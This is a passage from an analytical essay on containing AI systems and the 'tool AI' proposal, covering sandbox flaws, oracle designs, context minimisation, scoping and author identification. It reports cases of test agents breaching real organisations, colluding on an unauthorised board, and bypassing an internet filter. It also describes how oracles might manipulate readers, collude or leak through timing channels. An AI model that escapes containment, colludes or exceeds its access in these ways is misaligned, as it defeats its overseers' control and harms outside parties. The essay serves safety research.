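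Flaws in the containing software are more pressing because a system can exploit them without an accomplice. Operators usually run an untrusted program in a sandbox, software that isolates it from the rest of the machine. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested there were many more. An air gap, meaning no physical connection to any network, keeps the system off the internet but does not stop it from tampering with the tests, monitoring or hardware on its own side of the gap.

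They recommend several different kinds of barriers, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, and alarms that detect escape attempts. They also grade containment by how much of a burden it imposes. Light containment uses ordinary sandboxes and firewalls. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, as a reset does. Heavy containment is meant to hold against a superintelligence, for example by allowing only a few yes-or-no answers. They expect competition between developers to rule out heavy containment.

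### Test systems that reached real ones

Events in 2026 tested the first premise at two leading laboratories. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The tests had been misconfigured, and code from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026).

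The largest case involved OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigation, published as *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), traced the attack to agents that were probably its own and had been taking a security test. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, examined their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Isolation had failed both between the agents and the internet and among the agents themselves.

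METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers. A system that cared only about the current run could have had the same motive, because the score belongs to that run. This is a problem for anyone who relies on myopia, since the motive didn't require the long-range goals that Drexler includes in his picture of a dangerous agent.

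*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports another failure, on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

These cases are weak evidence about whether a properly sealed part service would hold. The systems in the security tests were agents assigned to hack and equipped for it, whereas a bracket designer needs a simulator but no network. The cases are better evidence about operators. Two companies with strong reasons to get isolation right wrongly believed they had it, in Anthropic's case because of mistakes in the set-up. They also found out late. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after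 Hugging Face had announced it. A safety case that relies on the first premise therefore needs evidence from attempts to break the actual installation, repeated whenever it changes.

### Why the answer is a channel too

Even if the operator closes every outside channel, the design file still leaves the building and somebody makes the bracket, so isolation can't guarantee that the bracket is safe. Lampson noticed this problem and set it aside. He wrote that, apart from leaking, a program can injure its customer by not performing as advertised, and he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He noted that wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence for a claim, but that evidence wouldn't protect people on a walkway if the bracket failed and dropped a pump on them.

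*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the same problem for oracles and finds considerable difficulties even there. An oracle that wanted more freedom might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes or make threats. It might also give answers that each look reasonable but change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. It could do this without its own network connection, because the people who read its answers have network access.

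The operator can't fix this by closing the output as well, because an answer is useful only if it can change what somebody does, and that makes it a way of affecting the world. Switching the oracle off every time before anyone sees its answer doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that such an oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but also none to give them a useful answer. The operator can only narrow the channel or change what the system stands to gain by misusing it.

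### How much an answer can carry

The width of the output can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among ten carries about 3.32 bits. A thousand such answers carry about 3,322 bits. At eight bits to the byte, that is about 415 bytes, or some seventy words of plain English. A one-megabyte design file carries up to eight million bits, as much as 2.4 million of the ten-way answers.

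A narrow output limits how much information can leave the system. If a model has 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, copying them out takes 1.6 trillion bits, or roughly 480 billion answers chosen from ten options. One such answer also can't hold a long persuasive message or a useful computer program. People can read every possible answer before they ask the question, which is perhaps more valuable. With ten options, they can consider what would happen if the system chose each one wrongly, which nobody could do for every possible megabyte file.

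But the number of bits measures how many alternatives there are, not how much is at stake. One bit is enough to convey whether a town should evacuate. A system that chose a thousand answers according to a plan would also have sent out a paragraph, if something outside combined them.

Unintended paths can carry more information than the intended one. If a tool gives one of ten possible answers and can deliver it at any second within a minute, the choice of second can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, while the answer itself carries at most 3.3. The operator can close this path by releasing every answer at a fixed time, which follows Lampson's rule that the customer determines what goes into such channels.

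The part service could easily reduce the spare room in its output. Suppose fifty dimensions define a bracket and each can take one of 10,000 values. The whole design then needs about 664 bits, or 83 bytes, so nearly all of the megabyte is spare room. If the model delivers only the fifty numbers and a separate program draws the file from them, the spare room disappears, along with the comment field. This gives the output the canonical form that Drexler wanted for his catalogue. However, the fifty numbers can still describe a bad bracket that holds the rated load in the simulator but cracks after a year of vibration.

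### Two kinds of oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracle designs meant to be safe under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its escape.

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. Even if it is cleverer than the people who wrote the list, it can't give any other answer. The questions can still be complex. For example, a funder could ask which of several research projects to support, fund both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

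The oracle has to be myopic, optimizing only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose users trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. This is fine if the users can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can't, the two oracles might collude on a combined message that nobody has vetted, even if each half is safe on its own.

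The counterfactual oracle may give answers of any length, and its safety comes from the reward. It works as follows:

1. People ask for a forecast of some quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

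Let *o* be the oracle's answer, and let *I* equal 1 when the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is −*I*(*F* − *o*)². The oracle maximises its expected reward by giving the value it expects *F* to have *if nobody reads the answer*. It can't increase the reward by influencing readers, because the reward is always 0 when someone reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a forecast, it partly fulfilled itself: the company made 70% of what it would have made anyway, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 with no forecast published, the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle's errors shrank to zero for unread forecasts but stayed above zero for the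 ones people read, as expected for an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts, would instead forecast 10.5, because 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be accurate only because publishing it raised the company's profit.

The design is attractive for forecasting disasters. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies, because the warning is meant to prevent the event. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

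The counterfactual design has practical limits. A machine has to be able to score the answer, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

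Both designs assume an oracle that maximises the reward its designers wrote down, but nobody can confirm this by reading a language model's weights. If training has produced something else, the low-bandwidth oracle is still partly protected, because the list limits what it can output, whatever its goal. The counterfactual oracle loses all its protection, because its answers can be any length and the incentive was its only safeguard. The short list is therefore the better choice for a system that people don't understand, even though it rules out most of what they would want to ask.

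### What text can do to a reader

In 2017 the worry about manipulative answers rested mainly on informal role-playing games, in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out. There is now experimental evidence that AI is very good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed people's attitudes more than either laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In another experiment, the AI also got people to give real money to charity.

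In these experiments the researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results show its ability to persuade, not whether a system would manipulate people unprompted. The isolation argument depends on ability, because its second premise claims that the system is *incapable* of unacceptable harm through its intended channels. The evidence is less direct in other ways. Giving to charity is very different from handing over a password, and the people in the study had not been told to guard anything. Canvassers may also be less persuasive when they have to type.

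The study also used conversations, in which the AI could adapt to each reply. The part service doesn't converse with the user. It takes one specification and returns one file. But the larger engineering system that Drexler sketched in 2015 begins with a program that discusses requirements with the user, and that program could adapt to the user's replies in the same way. An operator could give that discussion to a weaker model or replace it with a form.

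For the bracket, a red team can gather evidence on the second premise by training the model to produce designs that pass the simulator but fail in use, then counting how many an independent test rig catches. The model's persuasiveness doesn't affect the rig's results. There is no such test for advice on whom to hire or whether to sign a treaty, so an operator who wants that kind of advice from an isolated system has to rely on the judgement of the person reading it.

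## Does the task decide how much context a system needs?

An order to the part service leaves out the customer's name because a model can design a good bracket without it. Supporters of the tool proposal generalise from cases like this one. They hold that a narrowly described task settles how much a system has to know, and that the amount is usually too small to be dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

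1. People can divide useful work into bounded tasks.
2. Every bounded task has a sufficient context, meaning information that lets a system do the task as well as full knowledge of the situation would.
3. A sufficient context can leave out what a system would need in order to act against people.
4. A narrow description of the task keeps the system on that task.

If all four premises are true, people can get useful work from systems that know too little to plan against anyone. The second premise is nearly trivial, because full knowledge of the situation is itself a sufficient context. It is still an open question how much smaller a sufficient context can be, and the answer varies a lot with the kind of work.

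### Copying a strawberry

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrated the argument with the example of using an AI to copy a strawberry, which would take a good deal of new biology. People could give the system the whole job and tell it to succeed by any means necessary, or they could split the job into a series of separate tasks.

| The task as people word it | What would help with it | What the context can leave out |
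|---|---|---|
| Copy this strawberry by any means necessary | Biology, money, other laboratories, ways round anyone who objects | Nothing that the operator can be sure of |
| Design new experiments for this robotic equipment and rank them by expected knowledge gained for the cost | Biology, earlier results, what the equipment can do | Who wants the strawberry, who runs the laboratory |
| Check an experiment that another AI designed for errors and broken rules | The design, the rules, the limits of the equipment | Who will use the result, and what for |
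| Carry out this experiment on this equipment | The protocol and the instrument readings | Why anyone wants it done |

The first wording makes people part of the problem. If a safety inspector might close the laboratory, it helps to know the inspector's habits, so a system with that instruction has a reason to find them out. The same knowledge is of hardly any use for the three narrower tasks. The commenter adds that one model can do all three in separate sessions without knowing who or what produced the previous step, or whether it is working in the real world or in training. (In the last task the system acts on the world, which goes beyond tool AI, but a technician could follow the protocol instead.)

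The goal of producing a strawberry stays with the person or program that reads the rankings, picks an experiment and sets the next task, not with any of the sessions. That person or program still needs the knowledge that the sessions lack, so the arrangement is only as safe as whoever or whatever fills that role.

*The Family of "Least X" Principles*, an online guide to containing AI components, makes this a design rule called least context, under which each component receives only minimal information about the wider system. The information withheld includes the existence of other components, the overall architecture, deployment details, long-term goals, and anything about the user beyond the immediate task. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the military's need-to-know rule, under which people learn a secret only if their work requires it, whatever their rank.

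The guide gives examples of its rule but doesn't test it. A component that writes code gets little context and no user data. A component that checks code for security flaws needs information about the whole system's architecture and how it is deployed, and the guide also lets it reject code without anyone's approval. The strawberry series shows a milder version of this difference, since a checker needs the rules, which reveal what the people at the laboratory are worried about. Giving most components little context may concentrate information and authority in the ones that do the checking.

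### What the answer gives away

There is a limit to how far anyone can trim a context. The following derivation illustrates this using the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory.

Let *C* be the context, *Y* the right answer and *D* some fact the operator would like to keep from the system. The mutual information *I*(*D*;*C*) measures, in bits, how much a reader of *C* learns about *D* on average. Suppose the context is sufficient in the strict sense that it determines the right answer, so *Y* is a function of *C*.

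1. Anyone who has *C* can work out *Y*, so having both reveals no more about *D* than having *C* alone: *I*(*D*;*C*,*Y*) = *I*(*D*;*C*).
2. The information in the pair also splits into what *Y* reveals and what *C* adds for someone who already knows *Y*: *I*(*D*;*C*,*Y*) = *I*(*D*;*Y*) + *I*(*D*;*C*|*Y*).
3. Therefore *I*(*D*;*C*) = *I*(*D*;*Y*) + *I*(*D*;*C*|*Y*). The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*D*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*D*;*Y*).

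Any sufficient context reveals at least as much about *D* as the right answer does. The operator can reduce the last term, which is information that the answer doesn't depend on, but the first term is fixed unless the question changes.

Suppose the bracket customer has four plants. Hull and Aberdeen are by the sea, and Derby and Leeds are inland. Each is equally likely to need the bracket, and the operator would prefer not to reveal to the model which one does. Identifying one plant out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The service should choose stainless steel for salt air and ordinary steel elsewhere, and nothing else about the bracket depends on the plant. The answer separates the four plants into two pairs, so it reveals one bit, and every sufficient context must reveal at least one bit too. A specification that reads "salt air" reveals exactly one bit, while one that reads "Hull" reveals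 a second bit that the service doesn't need.

If the customer chooses the material and asks only for the shape, the right answer is the same for all four plants, and the minimum context required falls to zero. In this sense the task decides how much context the system needs, and a narrower question needs less. The customer, who already knew about the sea air, still has to take it into account when choosing the material.

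Now suppose the company asks a model to write to a supplier and negotiate a price. The company would like to protect the most it is willing to pay. If there are 16 equally likely limits and each calls for a different opening offer, the context must contain all four bits of information about the limit for the model to write the right letter. A good letter also depends on how badly each side needs the deal and how the supplier's manager responds to pressure. A negotiator needs these facts about people, though they are irrelevant to a bracket. The company could reduce the minimum context needed by choosing the offer itself and asking the model only for polite wording, but then the company would be doing the negotiating.

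Real contexts usually reveal more than the minimum, because an operator who needs the tool doesn't know the answer and has to include facts that might turn out to matter. In theory, an operator who knew the answer could always reach the minimum by supplying it as the context. The measure counts bits but doesn't account for how dangerous they are. It also describes what an ideal reader could learn on average, which may differ from what a real system recovers from a sparse context.

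### Work that is hard to divide

Engineering suits the argument well, but people want AI for many other things too. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes systems whose effects are large but stay within a chosen domain. The hope is that a system can be very capable at what people want from it while lacking the abilities that would make it dangerous. For example, an assistant that searches for new drugs would need to understand the chemical literature and design experiments, but it should not have a good model of human psychology or the skill to copy itself onto other computers. Mateusz gives AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that already works this way.

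Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the skills that produce great benefits are hard to separate from the skills that could do unacceptable damage. Examples include psychotherapy, medical research and software for life-critical systems, and Mateusz considers such domains common. Mateusz also rules out handing over the whole of AI safety research, because people don't understand the field well enough to say which effects would be safe, but allows the parts that people can reliably oversee or check. Some of the post's evidence is dated, such as an early 2025 example of a model that answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses well. The distinction between domains doesn't depend on those examples.

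Research strategy is a hard case for the first premise. Ranking a list of experiments is a bounded task, but somebody first has to decide what is worth knowing. A scientist deciding whether to abandon a line of work might consider failed attempts elsewhere, a funder's patience, and a half-remembered result from another field. Finding out what is relevant is a large part of the job, so although a sufficient context may well exist, nobody can specify it in advance. An operator can still make the task bounded by fixing the list of inputs, but risks leaving out an important one.

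Management has this problem too. "Which of these five machines should we service first?" is a bounded question with obvious inputs, but managers spend much of their day noticing which questions to ask. Another problem is that some management questions are about people. A system that advises on whom to promote needs to know who performs well, who is about to leave and who can't work together, which are facts the third premise is meant to exclude.

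Persuasion is easy to divide into short tasks with clear ends, such as writing a letter. But a model needs the same information to persuade a supplier as it would need to manipulate one. Persuasion therefore satisfies the first premise but not the third.

In a forum exchange with Yudkowsky, Drexler wrote that limited systems can excel at engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences with opposing teams, as long as each task has limits on time and resources. All three tasks can be bounded in this way, but a plan for dealing with a rival still needs an account of what the rival wants and will do, and a team that attacks a defence still has to think like an attacker. Of the three, only engineering design clearly needs no knowledge of how people behave.

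### One subject or one task

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky described a system that would think only about one application of nanotechnology. It is not supposed to think about AI design, its programmers or any other mind. Its developers would try to make it accept correction, and they would start it with no developed knowledge of the forbidden subjects. They would also use whatever partial view they have of its thinking to trigger an alarm if it starts to reason about minds.

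When the alarm sounds, he wants people to abandon that whole course of research. If they stop only the train of thought that set it off and carry on, he expects a later one to escape detection, with fatal results. Even an alarm that catches 95% of such episodes, each independently of the others, has about a 64% chance of missing at least one of twenty.

He was comparing this with a system of several AIs that watch one another for deception. Those AIs have to think about minds, and think adversarially, to do their job. He guessed that the nanotechnology system would be much safer, though he still expected it to fail. So he agrees with supporters of the tool proposal that what a system thinks about matters, but disagrees that confining it to a harmless subject is enough.

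Drexler's translator, by contrast, combines broad knowledge with a bounded task, and trimming its context can do little to make it safe. A faithful translation carries nearly all the information in the original, so by the inequality the context must reveal nearly all of it too. To translate a blackmail letter, for example, the system has to read it. Ordinary translation software is decent evidence that a system with broad knowledge can behave narrowly, although it is far less capable than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

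Operators of a general language model can't use Yudkowsky's version, because the model's weights already contain knowledge of minds and deception. The strawberry commenter hoped to get around this by switching off the abilities a task doesn't need, and suggested that some models already work this way, through a design called mixture of experts that uses only part of the network at a time. But Delcourt and colleagues point out that, despite the name, the parts are not experts in different subjects. The model selects parts again for each token, so it has no separate section for psychology that operators could turn off.

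A developer could instead train a new model on selected material. Mateusz notes that training for drug research needn't cover politics or society. Operators who use existing models can't do this, so they rely more on the fourth premise, that a narrow description keeps the system on its task.

### Experiments with less context

Most experiments on withholding context come from privacy research. Privacy researchers mainly worry that an outsider will extract a user's secrets from an AI assistant, whereas the tool proposal is meant to address what the assistant itself might do. Both approaches require deciding what context a task needs and withholding the rest, and the experiments test whether this can be done.

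*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits an assistant into two language models. The first, the minimiser, reads the task and the user's whole file and selects the information the task needs. The second receives only that selection and talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. Nothing the outside party writes reaches the minimiser, so a clever message can't influence the selection. If a legitimate request needs information that is missing, the system can ask the user.

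The team invented 20 people with 26 facts each and gave the assistant eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a recruiter. An attacker then asked for facts the task didn't call for and made up a reason to share them. In one example, the attacker claimed that aliens would attack the Earth unless the user revealed an age. On the easier part of the test set, an ordinary assistant built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private facts against plain questions and 45% against the attack. The split assistant protected 97% in both cases. With GPT-4, the attack reduced protection from 94% to 31% for the ordinary assistant and from 97% to 87% for the split one.

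With Gemini Ultra and plain questions, the protection reduced the share of appropriate questions that the assistant answered correctly from 99% to 89%, because the minimiser sometimes withheld facts that the task needed. Gemini Ultra had also produced the labels for which facts were appropriate to share, which inflates its scores. These models are now old, but the main result should hold for newer ones, since no argument can make a model reveal a fact that it doesn't have.

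Another of the team's comparisons, relevant to the strawberry example, varied how much the minimiser knew about the task. When the minimiser was given the exact scenario, such as recommending a film for tonight, the split assistant protected 96.8% of private facts on average. When it was given only the general domain, such as recommendations, the average was 68.6%. The figure fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for films, but only from 99.8% to 96.6% for table bookings, and it stayed at 100% for doctor's appointments. In most cases, a precise description of the task lets the minimiser withhold much more, as the task-framing argument predicts.

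The second model can work with little context only because the first has read the whole file. The part service avoids this by using a fixed form, but for less predictable work, a person or another AI has to see everything to decide what the tool may see.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, defined their target as the version of a prompt that reveals the least while keeping the quality of the answer above a set threshold. If the threshold is the quality that full information allows, this version is a sufficient context with as much as possible removed. Their program can keep each personal detail in a prompt, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. It starts with the most heavily censored version and restores a little at a time until the answer is good enough. If the answer should contain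 a deleted name, software puts the name back afterwards, so the model never needs it.

The study tested nine models on 533 prompts from four collections. On open-ended requests, GPT-5 did as well with 85.7% of the personal details deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer. For the smallest model, with half a billion weights, the program could delete only 19.3%. More capable models therefore need less personal information, which helps the case for the tool proposal. But the study removed details such as names, places and dates and kept the substance of each request, so a request for advice about a quarrel with a colleague would still describe the quarrel.

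When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to choose what to hide, the models mostly revealed more than they had to, tending to make a detail vaguer where deleting it would have done no harm. So an operator shouldn't rely on asking the tool what it needs to know. The search is more reliable, but for open-ended requests it has to compare each answer with one based on the full prompt, so the model sees everything at least once. An operator could avoid this by running the search on invented orders beforehand, then settling on a fixed form for the real ones.

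Later work applies the same idea to agents that browse the web. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that scores every element of a page from 0 to 10 on how sensitive it is, whatever the task, and again on how necessary it is to the current task. Separate scores make sense because a home address, for example, is equally sensitive in every task but necessary only in some, such as arranging a delivery. The project built 5,403 combinations of page and task from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, and kept 662 for testing.

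What a model needs can also change partway through a task. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) use this to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to trick it into giving a large discount. The system first turns the request into a database query. It then deletes the customer's message from the context before the model writes a reply from the results, so the added text is no longer there to influence the reply. They call this the context-minimization pattern.

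Another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also divides the work. To find this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to a separate model that can return only yes or no, so the most a malicious file can do is get counted as an invoice. They argue for the patterns through case studies and don't measure how well the patterns work. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees, and they accept less capable agents in exchange for security.

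### Keeping a model to its purpose

Researchers have tested part of the fourth premise under the name of scoping. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, define a scoped model as one that recognises whether a request fits its purpose, refuses the request if it doesn't, and still answers relevant requests well. A shopping assistant that gives coding advice fails this test. Their methods included the following:

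- A system prompt is a standing instruction, placed ahead of each request, that tells the model which kinds of request to answer.
- Fine-tuning trains the weights further on examples of what to answer and what to refuse.
- Circuit breakers retrain the model so that irrelevant requests disrupt its internal calculations and it can't produce a normal answer.
- A probe is a small separate program that reads the model's internal calculations and decides whether to let the request through.

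In one test, Yunis and colleagues restricted Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, to mathematics and programming. The "familiar" requests below are the kinds the trained methods had learned to refuse.

| Method | Relevant requests wrongly refused | Familiar irrelevant requests refused | Unfamiliar irrelevant requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 16% | 33% | 28% |
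| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

The results behind these averages vary a lot between tasks. Still, the system prompt did badly, and it is the method closest to the task-framing argument because it only describes the task. Delcourt and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to restrict two small Llama models to questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Prompting either changed little or made the models much worse.

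These models are all small, with at most about eight billion weights, and Yunis and colleagues found that scoping generally improved with size. The figures may therefore understate how well a leading 2026 model can be scoped. Still, they suggest that an operator who wants a narrow tool should train it to be narrow, or put a separate check in front of it, rather than rely on instructions alone.

A model that refuses irrelevant requests may still stray from its task while working on a relevant one, and the scoping tests don't measure that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while taking an assigned security test. Agents also stray in smaller ways during ordinary office work. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that web agents that lacked a detail often took it from other sources within reach, with an average rate of unauthorised disclosure of about 37%. So leaving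 a fact out of the context does little good if the system can look it up.

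## What a capable system can infer from little context

A system that can't look up a fact may still be able to infer it. The supporters' case depends on the system not knowing its situation, and leaving a fact out of the context keeps the system from knowing it only if the rest of the context gives no clues to it.

Most inferences need both the task's own data and knowledge from training. For example, a system that has learned manufacturers' catalogues may recognise a pump model from four bolt holes at the corners of a 120 mm by 85 mm rectangle. Without that knowledge, the holes would reveal nothing about pumps. How much a system can infer from a specification therefore depends on its training as well as on what the operator includes.

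| Detail in the specification | What it could reveal | Knowledge that the inference needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hole spacing and load | Purpose: the bracket holds a certain make of pump | Pump catalogues |
| A request to match the "existing" holes | Purpose: it replaces a part, which may have failed | How plants handle repairs |
| "Stainless, for salt air" | Owner: a site near the sea | Which industries build there |
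| A habitual phrase in the notes | Owner: one company, or even one engineer | Documents the company has published |
| A reference to the newest edition of a safety standard | Date: no earlier than that edition | When each edition came out |

Several weak clues can together narrow down who sent an order. Suppose a model could list 1,024 plants that might have sent it, all equally likely. The mention of salt air halves the list. The holes fit a pump that one plant in four uses, and the phrasing matches the drawings of one plant in sixteen. If the clues are independent, they leave 1,024 ÷ (2 × 4 × 16) = 8 plants. The operator can delete the phrasing without affecting the design, which brings the list back to 128, but the holes have to stay because the design needs them.

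Any language model trained on ordinary text will have learned, without any clues from the operator, that engineers inspect safety-critical parts and that companies test their AI systems. The operator can hope to withhold only the details, such as which inspector, plant and week are involved.

### The alien message and the falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) gives an extreme version of the objection. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. The changes stop after a month and a half, having delivered about four million bits. Researchers notice that neighbouring groups of bits resemble each other and conclude that the message is a picture. By the time the next picture arrives ten years later, one of their two leading theories, about objects in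 a five-dimensional space, is good enough to fit it.

The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humanity works out their psychology, talks them into providing internet access, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. By then, three days have passed for the senders since the conversation began. The humans stand for an AI, and the senders for its makers. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

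The humans in the story remember every picture, work for what amounts to half a billion years, and obtain an outside channel. A tool that its operators reset and isolate has none of these advantages, so the story counts against the tool proposal only in its claim about how much a reasoner can extract from a few pictures.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took the apple literally and tried to find out what the frames contain. The first few contain a lot. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly are enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and a third allows a guess at acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because the twenty-first frame repeats what the first twenty showed.

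The frames don't contain evidence that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side without approaching, which counts against Newton's law for anyone who doesn't know that there is a planet below. Simpler theories fit just as well, such as that the ground exerts a constant force on everything or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Distinguishing general relativity from Newton's theory took precise astronomy, including measurements of starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse. titotal also admits to tricking the reader, because the post's two pictures, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics drawn by software that contained no law of gravity.

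Some defenders of the story reply that titotal imagined a clever physicist instead of an ideal reasoner, which would consider every possible law of physics and favour those that can be written as the shortest programs. The known laws might fit into less than a kilobyte, and one image can supply a couple of megabytes, but most of that data describes the apple's colour and the light in the room. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the story that a bit of data reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that no bit can be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

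The two sides agree on the rule and disagree about how much it rules out. Yudkowsky's argument requires that the data carry some trace of the hidden fact, however faint, and that the reasoner be good enough to pick it up. titotal's argument requires rival explanations that fit the data equally well, because no amount of thought can separate them. Greater intelligence mainly reduces the number of clues required. With a billion possibilities, a reasoner that discards half of them at each clue needs about 30 clues, and one that discards a quarter needs about 72, but neither can narrow the possibilities without clues. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that any limit on a mind with arbitrarily large computing power also applies to everything less intelligent.

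I think titotal has the stronger argument about the apple, but it supports the tool proposal less than it seems to. titotal grants that no real system would have so little data. A language model doesn't have to derive physics from pictures, because its training data includes physics textbooks. It usually has to pick one item from a large stock of information it already has, which is much easier.

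### Naming the author of a text

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested how well language models infer personal facts from text. The models read comments by real Reddit users and guessed attributes such as location, income and sex. Their first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and the correct answer was among their top three guesses up to 95% of the time. Software that strips identifying details from text gave little protection.

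Models have since gone from inferring writers' attributes to naming some writers. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word draft about a Ukrainian television comedy. It named her with memory switched off, then again on a friend's computer, and again from a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier. It could not name friends who publish little, although for one of them it guessed two other people from the same private chat group. An informal follow-up on LessWrong, *claude knows who you are*, found that Opus 4.7 also recognised less famous writers but failed when the passage was much shorter.

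These are anecdotes, and one of Piper's readers suggested that the model names her because she is known for playing this game. A larger experiment makes that explanation unlikely. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest collection held 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been made public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One team member, who had helped run the conference, had ethics approval and handled the reviews alone.

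Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model, for 5%. On newly published texts, Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of Reddit comments. When it gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

This is close to the position of a sealed tool, which has one input, no memory of earlier runs and no way to look anything up. Even so, the best model identified the writer more than half of the time. A reset would have made no difference, because the knowledge was in the weights. The prompt asked for a name, so the experiment shows that the model can identify a writer when asked, but not how often it would do so while working on another task.

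The results also show that this ability depends on how well the model knows the writer. The team gave Opus 5.5 only each writer's name and asked how well it knew them. It named the author of 92% of the stories by people it said it knew well, but of under 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all. Thinking longer helped with writers in between. On Reddit users Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest. This gives operators another reason to limit the length of a run.

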